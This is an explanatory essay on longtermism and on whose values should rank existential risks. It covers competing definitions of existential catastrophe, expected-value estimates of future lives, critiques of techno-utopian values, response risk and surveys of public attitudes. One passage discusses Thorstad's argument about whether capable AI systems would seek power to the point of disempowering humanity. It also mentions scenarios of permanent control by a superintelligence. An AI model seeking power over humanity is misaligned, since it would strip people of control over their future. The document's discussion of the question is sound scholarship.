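# Whose Values Should Set Existential-Risk Priorities

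## What longtermist priority-setting is and why its values are disputed

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In practice, it has so far mainly been used to rank dangers. A foundation with a fixed budget, a ministry with a small staff and an AI company choosing which hazards to guard against cannot work on everything, so they must rank problems such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence, climate change and present-day poverty. Longtermists put dangers that could end humanity at or near the top, because the future that would be lost could contain vastly more people than are alive today. Critics reply that this ranking rests on moral premises few people share, and that decisions that put everyone at risk should take account of more than one moral view and be accountable to the public.

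In 2022 the United States Congress required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to attempt a comparison of this kind by assessing the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, a research organisation, did the work for the two agencies in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. The evidence they found was very uneven. A volcanic eruption of the largest class comes about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid three kilometres across hits the Earth about once in ten million. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to above 80%. For AI they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling, and they called the likelihood of a catastrophe deeply uncertain.

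Even a complete set of probabilities would not be enough to rank priorities. Someone would still have to decide how much worse extinction is than a war that kills a billion people but leaves survivors, and how much weight to give present suffering against a catastrophe that may never happen. The longtermist argument is one answer to these moral questions.

### The main terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave *existential risk* its wide meaning in 2002. Bostrom (2003) restates it as a risk whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Congress chose a narrower meaning in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, whose definitions limit the term to outcomes that would result in human extinction. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify under Bostrom's definition but not under the statute,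 so two agencies could use the same phrase and draw up different lists of risks.

A *global catastrophic risk* is the risk of an event that would kill a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. Willis and colleagues cite a paper submitted to the United Nations that uses a much lower threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. Cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million people a year, yet the paper's definition does not seem meant to cover it. Willis and colleagues infer that the definition was meant for sudden, novel events, and they note that leaving out ongoing causes of death may affect which hazards governments prioritize.

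*Expected value* is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over outcomes. A programme with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 lives has an expected value of five lives, the same as a programme certain to save five. Much of what follows depends on whether a decision-maker should still treat programmes with the same expected value as equals when one has a very small chance of saving a very large number of lives.

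Utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce. Total utilitarians add up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, so they think adding a person with a good life improves the world. Philosophers call this method of comparing outcomes the total view. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology, towards much longer lives, greater intelligence or existence as software. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) groups total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism under a critical name, the techno-utopian approach.

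Longtermism can be weak or strong. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, say the weak version treats the long-term future as one key moral priority among others, while the strong version treats it as the most important one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, define the strong version precisely. They claim that in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends money it could use for any cause, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as starting about a hundred years after the decision.

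A weak longtermist can fund pandemic preparedness and malaria nets from the same budget and argue about the split, but a strong longtermist has to justify the nets by their effects on the far future.

### The standard argument

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill reduced the argument to three premises, quoted in the review *The New Moral Mathematics*: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better.

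The argument assumes that future people count, a moral premise that is easy to accept. It also makes the stronger assumption that well-being does not matter less merely because it comes later. Giving it less weight for that reason alone is called pure time preference. Even at a rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers reject discounting well-being in this way, though economists and policymakers commonly discount future income. A separate, factual reason to discount is that distant people may never exist. According to Schmidt and Barrett, the economist Tyler Cowen puts the yearly risk of extinction so high that he would give most of the weight to people living within the next few millennia.

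How many future people there will be is mostly an empirical question. Greaves and MacAskill estimate the number by multiplying how long humanity might last by how many people might live in each century. If humanity stayed on Earth for about a million years, a plausible lifespan for a mammal species, with 10 billion lives a century, there would be 10^14 (100 trillion) future people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper reaches the same figure by assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, again with 10 billion lives a century. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) cites an estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far. Even if humanity stays on Earth, these estimates imply about a thousand future people for each person who has ever lived.

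Estimates of the number of future lives are much larger in scenarios with space settlement or digital minds, which are conscious minds running on computers. In the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill take from Newberry, the Earth with digital minds has 10^18 future lives, a settled Solar System has 10^27, and a settled Milky Way with digital minds has 10^45.

These figures are easy to misread. The numbers from 10^18 to 10^45 are the sizes of single scenarios, before weighting by probability, but Schmidt and Barrett, for instance, give them as the range of *expected* future people. Greaves and MacAskill offer three estimates of the expected number. Their restricted estimate, 10^14, gives no chance to space settlement or digital minds. Their low estimate is 10^18, and their main estimate is 10^24, which they regard as the least that any reasonable person should expect.

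The jump from the first figure to the last comes from the largest scenarios. A one-in-ten-thousand credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way alone adds 10^32 people to the expected total, whereas a 50% chance of no future people only halves it. The count also depends on a moral judgement. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones, so a reader who doubts that software can have well-being would exclude the digital scenarios.

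The predictable effects of most actions fade with time, which casts some doubt on the third premise, that we can make the far future go better. Greaves and MacAskill answer by pointing to "persistent states", conditions that the world would stay in for an extremely long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest case, and permanent control by an artificial superintelligence, or by a dictator who uses one, would be another. If spending today shifts the odds between a good and a bad persistent state, its effects do not fade. With 10^14 people to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point means a million more lives in expectation.

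To see whether such spending beats the best near-term charity, they compare it with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of how many lives, or the equivalent in value, each $100 saves.

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10^24 people) | Low estimate (10^18) | Restricted estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
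| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from artificial superintelligence | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main estimate, bednets do far worse than the longtermist options. On the restricted estimate, they do much better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic preparedness, and only the AI work does better than bednets. The AI estimate also has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, but they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide the estimate. So if a reader sets aside space settlement and digital minds, the only longtermist option that still outperforms bednets does so on the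 basis of two informed guesses. The figures also describe the world of 2021, when very little money went to AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill are not sure that their thesis would hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the long term.

Two further empirical doubts bear on the third premise. The first is that the yearly risk of extinction may stay high. If it does, humanity will probably die out in a later century even if it survives this one, and acting now will gain far fewer than 10^14 lives. As Schmidt and Barrett point out, the case for looking millions of years ahead arguably depends on the contested assumption that risk will become very low once we get through the next century or so.

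The other doubt is specific to AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help agents with many different goals, but says leading arguments do not show that such agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He relies partly on GPT-4o's sensible answers to hypothetical questions, which are weak evidence about the behavior of much more capable systems acting on their own. His demand for a stronger argument does not depend on that evidence.

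The short version of the argument also relies on an unstated moral assumption. Preventing extinction gains 10^14 lives only if adding good lives makes the world better. Rival views in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, deny this, and on some of them most of the gain disappears. Longtermism can take a form that doesn't depend on that gain, and PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, distinguishes it from the claim that preventing extinction is particularly valuable. Someone who sees no value in adding people can still want to protect those who will exist anyway from permanent tyranny.

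A claim about how much good an action does also doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. Schmidt and Barrett connect the two through a duty of beneficence, a weighty duty to promote the good, which other duties can still override. The calculations in the table rely on expected value as well. Greaves and MacAskill think their case holds under changes to most of their moral assumptions, but they say it may need their assumption about how to treat very small probabilities.

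### How the idea developed

The idea behind longtermism predates the term. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference was between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation had only just begun.

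Bostrom estimated the size of this loss in a 2003 article. He started from the roughly 10^13 stars in our local supercluster of galaxies and the computing power that a very advanced civilisation could draw from each. Dividing the total by the computing power needed to simulate a human mind, he concluded that every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes about 10^38 lives. He still argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the potential lives, while extinction loses all of them. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For a standard utilitarian, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

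Toby Ord made the case to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020), where he defined existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. MacAskill came to the subject through his concern with global poverty. In a 2022 *Publishers Weekly* interview, "Future People Count," he recalled giving over 10% of his income to global health charities and starting effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence to do the most good. His 2021 paper with Hilary Greaves is the best-known academic statement of longtermism, and his 2022 book is the best-known popular one.

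Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) then brought supporters and critics together in *Essays on Longtermism*. Its chapters discuss whether longtermism is true, how far anyone can predict or control the far future, which priorities follow and what institutions would have to change. In one chapter, *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney find that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is correct. Greaves co-wrote the 2021 case for longtermism, which makes this narrower claim a substantial qualification.

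### The dispute

Longtermism troubles many people because its influence has spread beyond academia. *The New Moral Mathematics* cites an estimate that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, though this predates the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's most prominent backers. A report by the UN Secretary-General has mentioned existential risk, and a British prime minister has cited Ord. Cremer and Kemp object that a small group, concentrated at a few elite universities and funded largely by the very rich, is steering decisions for everyone according to an ethics most people do not hold. Their objection does not depend on that ethics being false. Philosophers have reached no consensus on moral theory, and if a policy based on the wrong theory goes badly, it will harm people who had no say in it.

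Longtermists answer that ordinary politics already leaves out most of the people it affects. Greaves and MacAskill observe that a pundit who takes the "long-term" view is usually talking about the next five or ten years, and that we look much further ahead only on climate change and nuclear waste. Schmidt and Barrett point out that future people cannot vote, lobby or buy anything, so governments and markets have little reason to serve them. On the restricted estimate, people alive now are fewer than one in ten thousand of all those living or still to come, so even a perfectly fair vote among them would be a vote by a tiny minority with its own interests at stake.

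That reply is strongest for people who will exist whatever we decide and will have to live with our waste, climate and institutions. It is weaker for extinction, because the people left out of the vote would never exist, and views in population ethics disagree about whether anyone would have lost anything. The fact that future people can't speak for themselves also doesn't show that any particular group of living people is entitled to speak for them.

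Someone who has to rank these risks, or judge someone else's ranking, can start by identifying the values it depends on, checking who holds them, and recalculating the ranking under rival moral views. They can then test whether the ranking is fair between generations and combine results that conflict. The last step is to decide who should have a say, including on behalf of people not yet born, and how.

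## Finding the values inside a definition of existential risk

A definition of existential risk does part of the ranking, because dangers that fall outside it are never ranked. Its wording often hides the values involved. A reader can find them by asking who must suffer a loss, what they must lose, and how much of it must be lost permanently for the loss to count. The reader can then test the definition on futures that people with different values would judge differently. When two definitions classify the same future differently, the difference usually reflects a moral disagreement.

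### Four definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted the dangers into four groups, of which only the first has to involve extinction. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", people survive but can never develop into posthumanity, the stage he hopes advanced technology will lead to. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", posthumanity arrives but gradually loses what we value.

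Bostrom's 2013 revision of the definition covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for "desirable future development". Cremer and Kemp point out that his accompanying typology depends on technological maturity, the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches that level, even if nobody dies early.

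Ord's wording, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, omits technological maturity. The forum post *What is existential security* explains that extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia could destroy this potential.

Five years earlier, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, had proposed defining existential catastrophe as "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever we care about. They wanted to account for cases such as a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, yet everyone had the same reasons to prevent the takeover as to prevent any existential catastrophe. Measured in expected value, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, and the escape is a separate, huge gain, which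 they call a "eucatastrophe", a word borrowed from Tolkien.

The simplest alternative is to count deaths. The last column of the table uses a threshold of 10% of humanity dying, the example Cremer and Kemp give for global catastrophic risk.

### Five futures under each definition

| Does this future count as a catastrophe? | Technological maturity (Bostrom) | Long-term potential (Ord) | Expected value (Cotton-Barratt and Ord) | Deaths of 10% or more |
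|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the future looked good on balance | Yes |
| A war kills 80% of people, then humanity recovers | No | No | Only if recovery looked unlikely, or present lives carry great weight | Yes |
| A lasting global tyranny | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it kills on that scale |
| A fair, sustainable society with no technological progress for a billion years | Yes | Unsettled | Depends on what has value | No |
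| Flourishing artificial minds replace humans | No | No | No, if their well-being counts | Only if the change kills people |

The agreement about extinction assumes that it is not worse to be alive, and Bostrom states openly that his category of bangs presupposes this. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that some people deny that extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because of what humans do to other animals. Many of them would still want a word for a permanent tyranny, so she sees a use for a concept wider than extinction.

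The war would kill more than six billion people today, but two of the four definitions don't count it as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls such disasters "endurable" and puts a ten-year Nazi-style empire in the same class, though he adds that endurable does not mean acceptable. Leaving the war out reflects the value judgment that a disaster matters mostly for its effect on the whole course of the future. Someone who thinks killing a living person is far worse than failing to create a possible one will prefer to count deaths. On the expected-value definition, whether the war counts also depends on how likely recovery seemed at the time. If the survivors seemed to have one chance in ten of rebuilding, the war was an existential catastrophe and the recovery was a eucatastrophe.

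A definition that counts only deaths excludes the tyranny if the regime keeps its subjects alive. The other three definitions include it because they also count losses of freedom and well-being.

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition puts the fair society, with its billion years of equitable, sustainable life, in the same category as extinction by nuclear war, which they expect most people to find unintuitive. On the expected-value definition, whether the society is a catastrophe depends on how many people one expected to live. With 10 billion lives a century, the society would contain 10^17 lives. A total utilitarian who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10^24 future lives would say that the society loses all but a ten-millionth of the future's value. On their restricted estimate of 10^14, a guaranteed billion years is a thousandfold gain, and the same society is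 a eucatastrophe. An egalitarian might welcome the society regardless of how many people lived in it.

Ord's wording doesn't settle the case, but Cremer and Kemp show which way he leans. He warns of "desired dystopias" in which an ideology has led people to renounce technological progress. He also has a factual reason, since he thinks a complete halt would leave humanity to die out from natural hazards. Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis showing that existing technology and redirected resources could not protect us from these hazards.

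On artificial minds, *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude the value of other beings. Greaves reasons that, from an impartial point of view, humans are special for their intelligence and their capacity for well-being, so replacement by successors with both need not be a loss. This assumes that the machines are conscious and that humankind has no claim to continue for its own sake. A person who cares about humankind as people care about a family or a culture would call the replacement extinction, and it would also count as extinction under the United States statute. If the measure is the number of deaths, replacement counts when it happens through a violent takeover but not when it happens through a slow fall in births.

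The interpretation of one word can change which outcomes count as existential risks. Bostrom observes that if "desirable" refers especially to people now alive, who mostly don't want to die, then a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because almost all of them would miss it. He leaves the problem unresolved.

### What "potential" and "value" leave open

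Greaves considers several readings of "potential" and concludes that, on the most sensible one, it just means expected value. If it meant the value of the best future that is still possible, a tyranny with a 1% chance of overthrow would destroy no potential, because the best future would still be possible. Defining it as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could also fails, because people fear permanent tyranny precisely when they do not expect humanity to act well.

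She admits that the fraction of expected value that must be lost is somewhat arbitrary, and that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable thresholds. For example, a tyranny might be worth nothing while it lasts and have a 30% chance of giving way to the future we would otherwise have had. It would destroy 70% of expected value, so it would be an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one.

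Cremer and Kemp think this vagueness makes the definitions unfit for rigorous risk assessment. Nobody has specified how severe the loss must be, how likely it must be to last, or how probable an event must be to count. They also object that abstract wording hides values without removing them, and they argue that in practice the definitions are filled in with techno-utopian values. The last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells admiringly on expansion into space, and the book treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. It does not explain why a good future would require farming, or the cities and states that often came with it. Cremer and Kemp give Bostrom some credit because readers who can see his transhumanism can reject it or allow for it.

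The objection about concealed values seems to me the more serious of the two for anyone judging a ranking. An analyst can deal with an arbitrary threshold by reporting results at both 50% and 90%, but two analysts who leave "value" undefined may never find out why their lists differ.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to divide the field into four areas. *Extinction ethics* covers how good or bad human extinction would be, and *existential ethics* covers the merits of different forms of society, including which ones would be dystopias. The study of *catastrophic risks* covers what causes global catastrophes and how probable they are, and the study of *extinction risks* covers whatever raises the probability of extinction, including lesser catastrophes. For an engineered pandemic, epidemiologists could estimate the chance that it kills a tenth of humanity, and a wider team could estimate the chance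 that the aftermath kills the survivors. Neither group would have to decide how much unborn generations matter, or whether a surveillance state is an acceptable means of prevention. Cremer and Kemp note that journalists have often confused these subjects by reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe over the next century as the chance of extinction.

Greaves takes a fairly similar view. She doubts that a purely descriptive definition would cover all the cases that matter, but she suggests using the value-laden concept to pick out events and then analysing those events in more neutral terms. Separating the four subjects makes disagreements easier to locate, though it can't produce a value-free ranking. Someone who measures catastrophes in deaths has already decided to leave out a bloodless tyranny, and a funder choosing between programmes must eventually consider the four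 subjects together.

### The Long Reflection

Ord responds to the charge that nobody has defined humanity's potential by saying that the definition can wait. Humanity should first reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low, and can then begin what he calls the Long Reflection, a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. The risk has to be extremely low or keep falling, because small yearly risks add up. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten thousand.

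Cremer and Kemp find the plan circular, because humanity cannot know it is safe from existential risk until it knows what an existential risk is, and on Ord's account that knowledge depends on the reflection that comes afterwards. They also offer a reasonable reply to this objection. Almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could close off many futures that people with very different values consider good. Governments can guard against such events without a complete theory of the good.

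The counter-reply works well for extinction but helps little when one group's safety measure is another group's catastrophe. A transhumanist sees slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while others see faster progress as the threat. Keeping options open is not neutral either, because nobody wants to preserve the option of a dystopia, and someone has to decide which futures are dystopias. Institutions powerful enough to bring the risk close to zero before the reflection begins might also be powerful enough to control what it concludes. Despite these problems, Ord's proposal still gives a good reason to prefer safety measures that later generations can undo.

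### Lasting changes short of catastrophe

Longtermists disagree about whether existential catastrophe is the right focus. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues against Bostrom's Maxipok rule, under which anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The paper's main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the government, but on these figures creating it would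 be worthwhile only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

Maxipok would be a safe rule if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers three reasons to believe this. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually reach a near-best society. But a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it.

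Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would approach. But the badness of suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, because a hell ten times larger seems roughly ten times worse. Even a tiny chance of a vast hell could then make humanity's survival worse in expectation than extinction, which is contrary to Maxipok. The remaining reason is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than the rest that only they matter. Even then, rival groups might divide space between them. If the group pursuing the best uses controlled 30% of the resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value, which is close to neither zero nor the maximum.

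Smaller improvements can compete with preventing extinction only if they last. The paper suggests two ways they might. Artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas) could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly and check their goals against stored originals. Star systems may also be so easy to defend that the first division of space becomes permanent. Forethought's paper puts the chance of some such lock-in this century at least as high as the chance of extinction. Nobody has yet tested the technology behind either mechanism in this role, so the comparison rests mostly on judgement.

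For ranking priorities, *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a broader category of "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. That is one five-hundredth of Greaves's lower threshold. The legal rights of digital beings, the ownership of space and the distribution of power over advanced AI would become candidates for funding. So would clauses that force governments to renew major treaties or let them lapse. Some measures against extinction would rank lower because they do lasting damage.

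This approach puts more weight on contested values. People who disagree about what makes a good society can often agree that extinction would be terrible, but they have much less reason to agree that a world government would make the future 5% worse. Someone who values order above diversity might think such a government would make the future 5% better, and would then choose it.

### Response risk

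The world government is a case of response risk, the harm that measures against a risk may do. Cremer and Kemp say the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change includes response risk in its assessments, while existential-risk research tends to neglect it. They give historical reasons for concern. The threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. It adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and the act's provisions broadly underpin today's surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more emergency powers were associated with more deaths, after controlling for the disaster's severity and size. That correlation may have other explanations, such as weak states relying more on emergency powers.

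Their most prominent example is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls and some grey ones, but so far no black ball, which is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that anybody could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

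Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing acts that almost everyone opposes, and they cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

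Cremer and Kemp write that the hypothesis "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance", and they call surveillance and preventive policing Bostrom's preferred solution. His paper doesn't go that far. Bostrom says that arguing for the truth of the hypothesis is not a primary purpose of the paper, and he regards the question as open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. He also says that his points would need further analysis, alongside considerations outside the paper, before they could lead to definitive policy. His summary for policymakers does state that a general capacity to deal with black balls "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". It also describes milder, partial protections, such as background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

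Cremer and Kemp's worry about misuse still has some basis. In the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper*, an early reader thought the passage about fitting everyone with a monitored "freedom tag" was clearly hypothetical, but expected people to report it as a recommendation. Cremer and Kemp also quote a 2021 article for general readers. It urges people with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilise civilisation, and a government that wanted more surveillance could easily leave out the "might".

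The values behind the hypothesis are less techno-utopian than this criticism suggests. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold for devastation well below existential catastrophe, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore accept his argument. Techno-utopian values have more influence on the choice of remedy. According to Cremer and Kemp, he dismisses giving up technological development as hardly realistic and so harmful that it would itself be a catastrophe. A general halt can't be a solution if the goal is technological maturity, but someone who judges policies by the number of deaths could weigh it against other options. Cremer and Kemp also point to more limited bans, such as the 1976 convention against military weather modification, which seems to have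 curtailed research in that field.

The definition also determines whether response risk is counted at all. Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone from 3% to 1%, but would add a 3% chance of a permanent tyranny that kills few people. An analyst who counts deaths would record a gain of two percentage points, while one who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction would record a loss of one.

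## Checking how widely those values are held

Cremer and Kemp's claim that most people do not share techno-utopian values is empirical, and psychologists have gathered a fair amount of evidence on it. Those values include several beliefs that a person can hold separately. Someone may, for example, care about people living a thousand years from now but deny that creating more of them would improve the world, or think extinction far worse than any other disaster but have no wish for humanity to settle the galaxy. Finding out how representative a ranking is therefore requires checking each belief on its own.

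### How bad people think extinction is

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) first tested whether people think human extinction is bad. Asked to choose between "bad" and "not bad", 78% of 183 American adults called it bad. On seven-point scales, they felt strongly that humanity needs to prevent extinction (average 6.0) and leaned towards giving this work priority over areas of government such as education and health care (average 5.4, where 4 is the midpoint).

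The main experiments adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Schubert and his co-authors say that people who choose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

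Parfit's smaller war killed 99% of people. The researchers lowered the figure to 80% to make recovery more plausible, which also makes it easier to find extinction uniquely bad. If only deaths matter, the difference between no catastrophe and the smaller one is four times the difference between the smaller one and extinction, compared with 99 times in Parfit's version. Even so, only 50 of the 213 British participants who gave the expected ranking (23%) found extinction uniquely bad.

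Other participants read altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could still have a long future if 80% died, but not if everyone did. The last described a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

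| Share finding extinction uniquely bad | British public | US public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes alone | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out everyone who did not give the expected ranking, because the researchers did not ask them the second question. That matters most for the Oxford students, since only 65 of the 99 who read just the outcomes gave that ranking. The students who found extinction uniquely bad were therefore 24% of all 99.

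Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility results mostly fit this explanation, though the increase for sterility among Americans fell just short of statistical significance. People who were better at resisting intuitive but wrong answers on a test were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view, but they compared different people and did not track whether anyone changed their mind.

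The version with a very good future is the most useful for judging how representative longtermist values are, because it separates people's values from their forecasts. The Americans in the first study expected the future to be about as good as the present. Someone who expects this could share the longtermists' values and still think there is less to lose. Once participants had the optimistic forecast, most gave the longtermist answer.

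That answer falls well short of longtermism, however. The scenario made the good future certain, whereas real programmes only shift probabilities slightly. Its description of extinction included the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, which some participants may have minded more than the absence of future people. And a total utilitarian who accepts even the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives must think the second difference is more than ten thousand times the first, but participants only had to say which difference was greater.

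### Whether more happy people make a better world

The standard argument assumes that adding good lives improves the world. Schubert and his co-authors asked their first American group about this directly, and the average answer was 4.45 out of 7, barely above the midpoint. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, examined the question more closely in nine experiments with 5,776 participants and found that people thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. These participants did not share many philosophers' intuition that creating a happy person is morally neutral. On this point, longtermists seem closer to ordinary opinion than some of their academic critics.

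The participants did not add up well-being as a total utilitarian would, though. In one experiment, Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy, as if falling in love, and the rest extremely unhappy, as if under torture. On average, they said about 76% of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. They may have thought torture was more intense than love, so a second experiment used a scale from −100 to +100 with matching levels of happiness and suffering. The average was still 72% when both were extreme and 65% when both were mild.

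Suppose humanity avoids extinction, and 70% of future people are extremely happy while 30% suffer just as extremely. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would think that future well worth saving, but by the average standard in the second experiment, it would be slightly worse than no world at all.

People care about average happiness as well as total happiness. Some participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were less miserable than the rest, because that raised the average. Participants' preference for the better total grew stronger when the researchers prompted them to reflect. Caviola and colleagues also describe an earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, in which 46% of participants thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one, but only 35% thought so when the lives were merely good. Some participants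 mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so they may have doubted that the larger population could live so well.

There is a little evidence on a related puzzle, the non-identity problem. Policies can change when people conceive and therefore who is born, so a harmful policy may leave nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, an online survey, counted 135 mentions of the problem in participants' written comments. In 116 (86%), the problem had made no difference to the participant's answer, and in 14 it had been decisive. The count covers only people who chose to mention the problem, so it is a weak guide to what everyone else thinks.

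### How far ahead concern reaches

Almost everybody says that future generations matter. For *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues wrote a questionnaire using MacAskill's and Ord's books and some statements from ChatGPT. They kept seven statements, including that we should consider the long-term consequences of our actions and that improving the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time". The second is nearly the definition of weak longtermism. Average agreement in a sample of about 400 people was 5.97 out of 7.

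Few people would disagree that long-term consequences matter, so agreeing with the questionnaire's statements doesn't make someone a longtermist. In the team's first study, which used a 17-statement version, the 52 people who called themselves longtermists averaged 5.85, only slightly higher than the other 345, who averaged 5.57. The share of people who call themselves longtermists also depends on how they are asked. Those 52 were 13% of the sample, but the researchers had put the question only to people who already knew of longtermism. When the team later gave 1,535 people a short description first, 976 (64%) said they were longtermists.

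People gave various reasons for thinking extinction bad. On a seven-point scale, the pain of those who died scored 5.6, about the same as failing in a duty to future generations and losing human progress. Preventing future people from having good lives scored 5.4. Losing any chance of an ideal society scored only 4.7, although the prospect of a wonderful future is central to the techno-utopian case.

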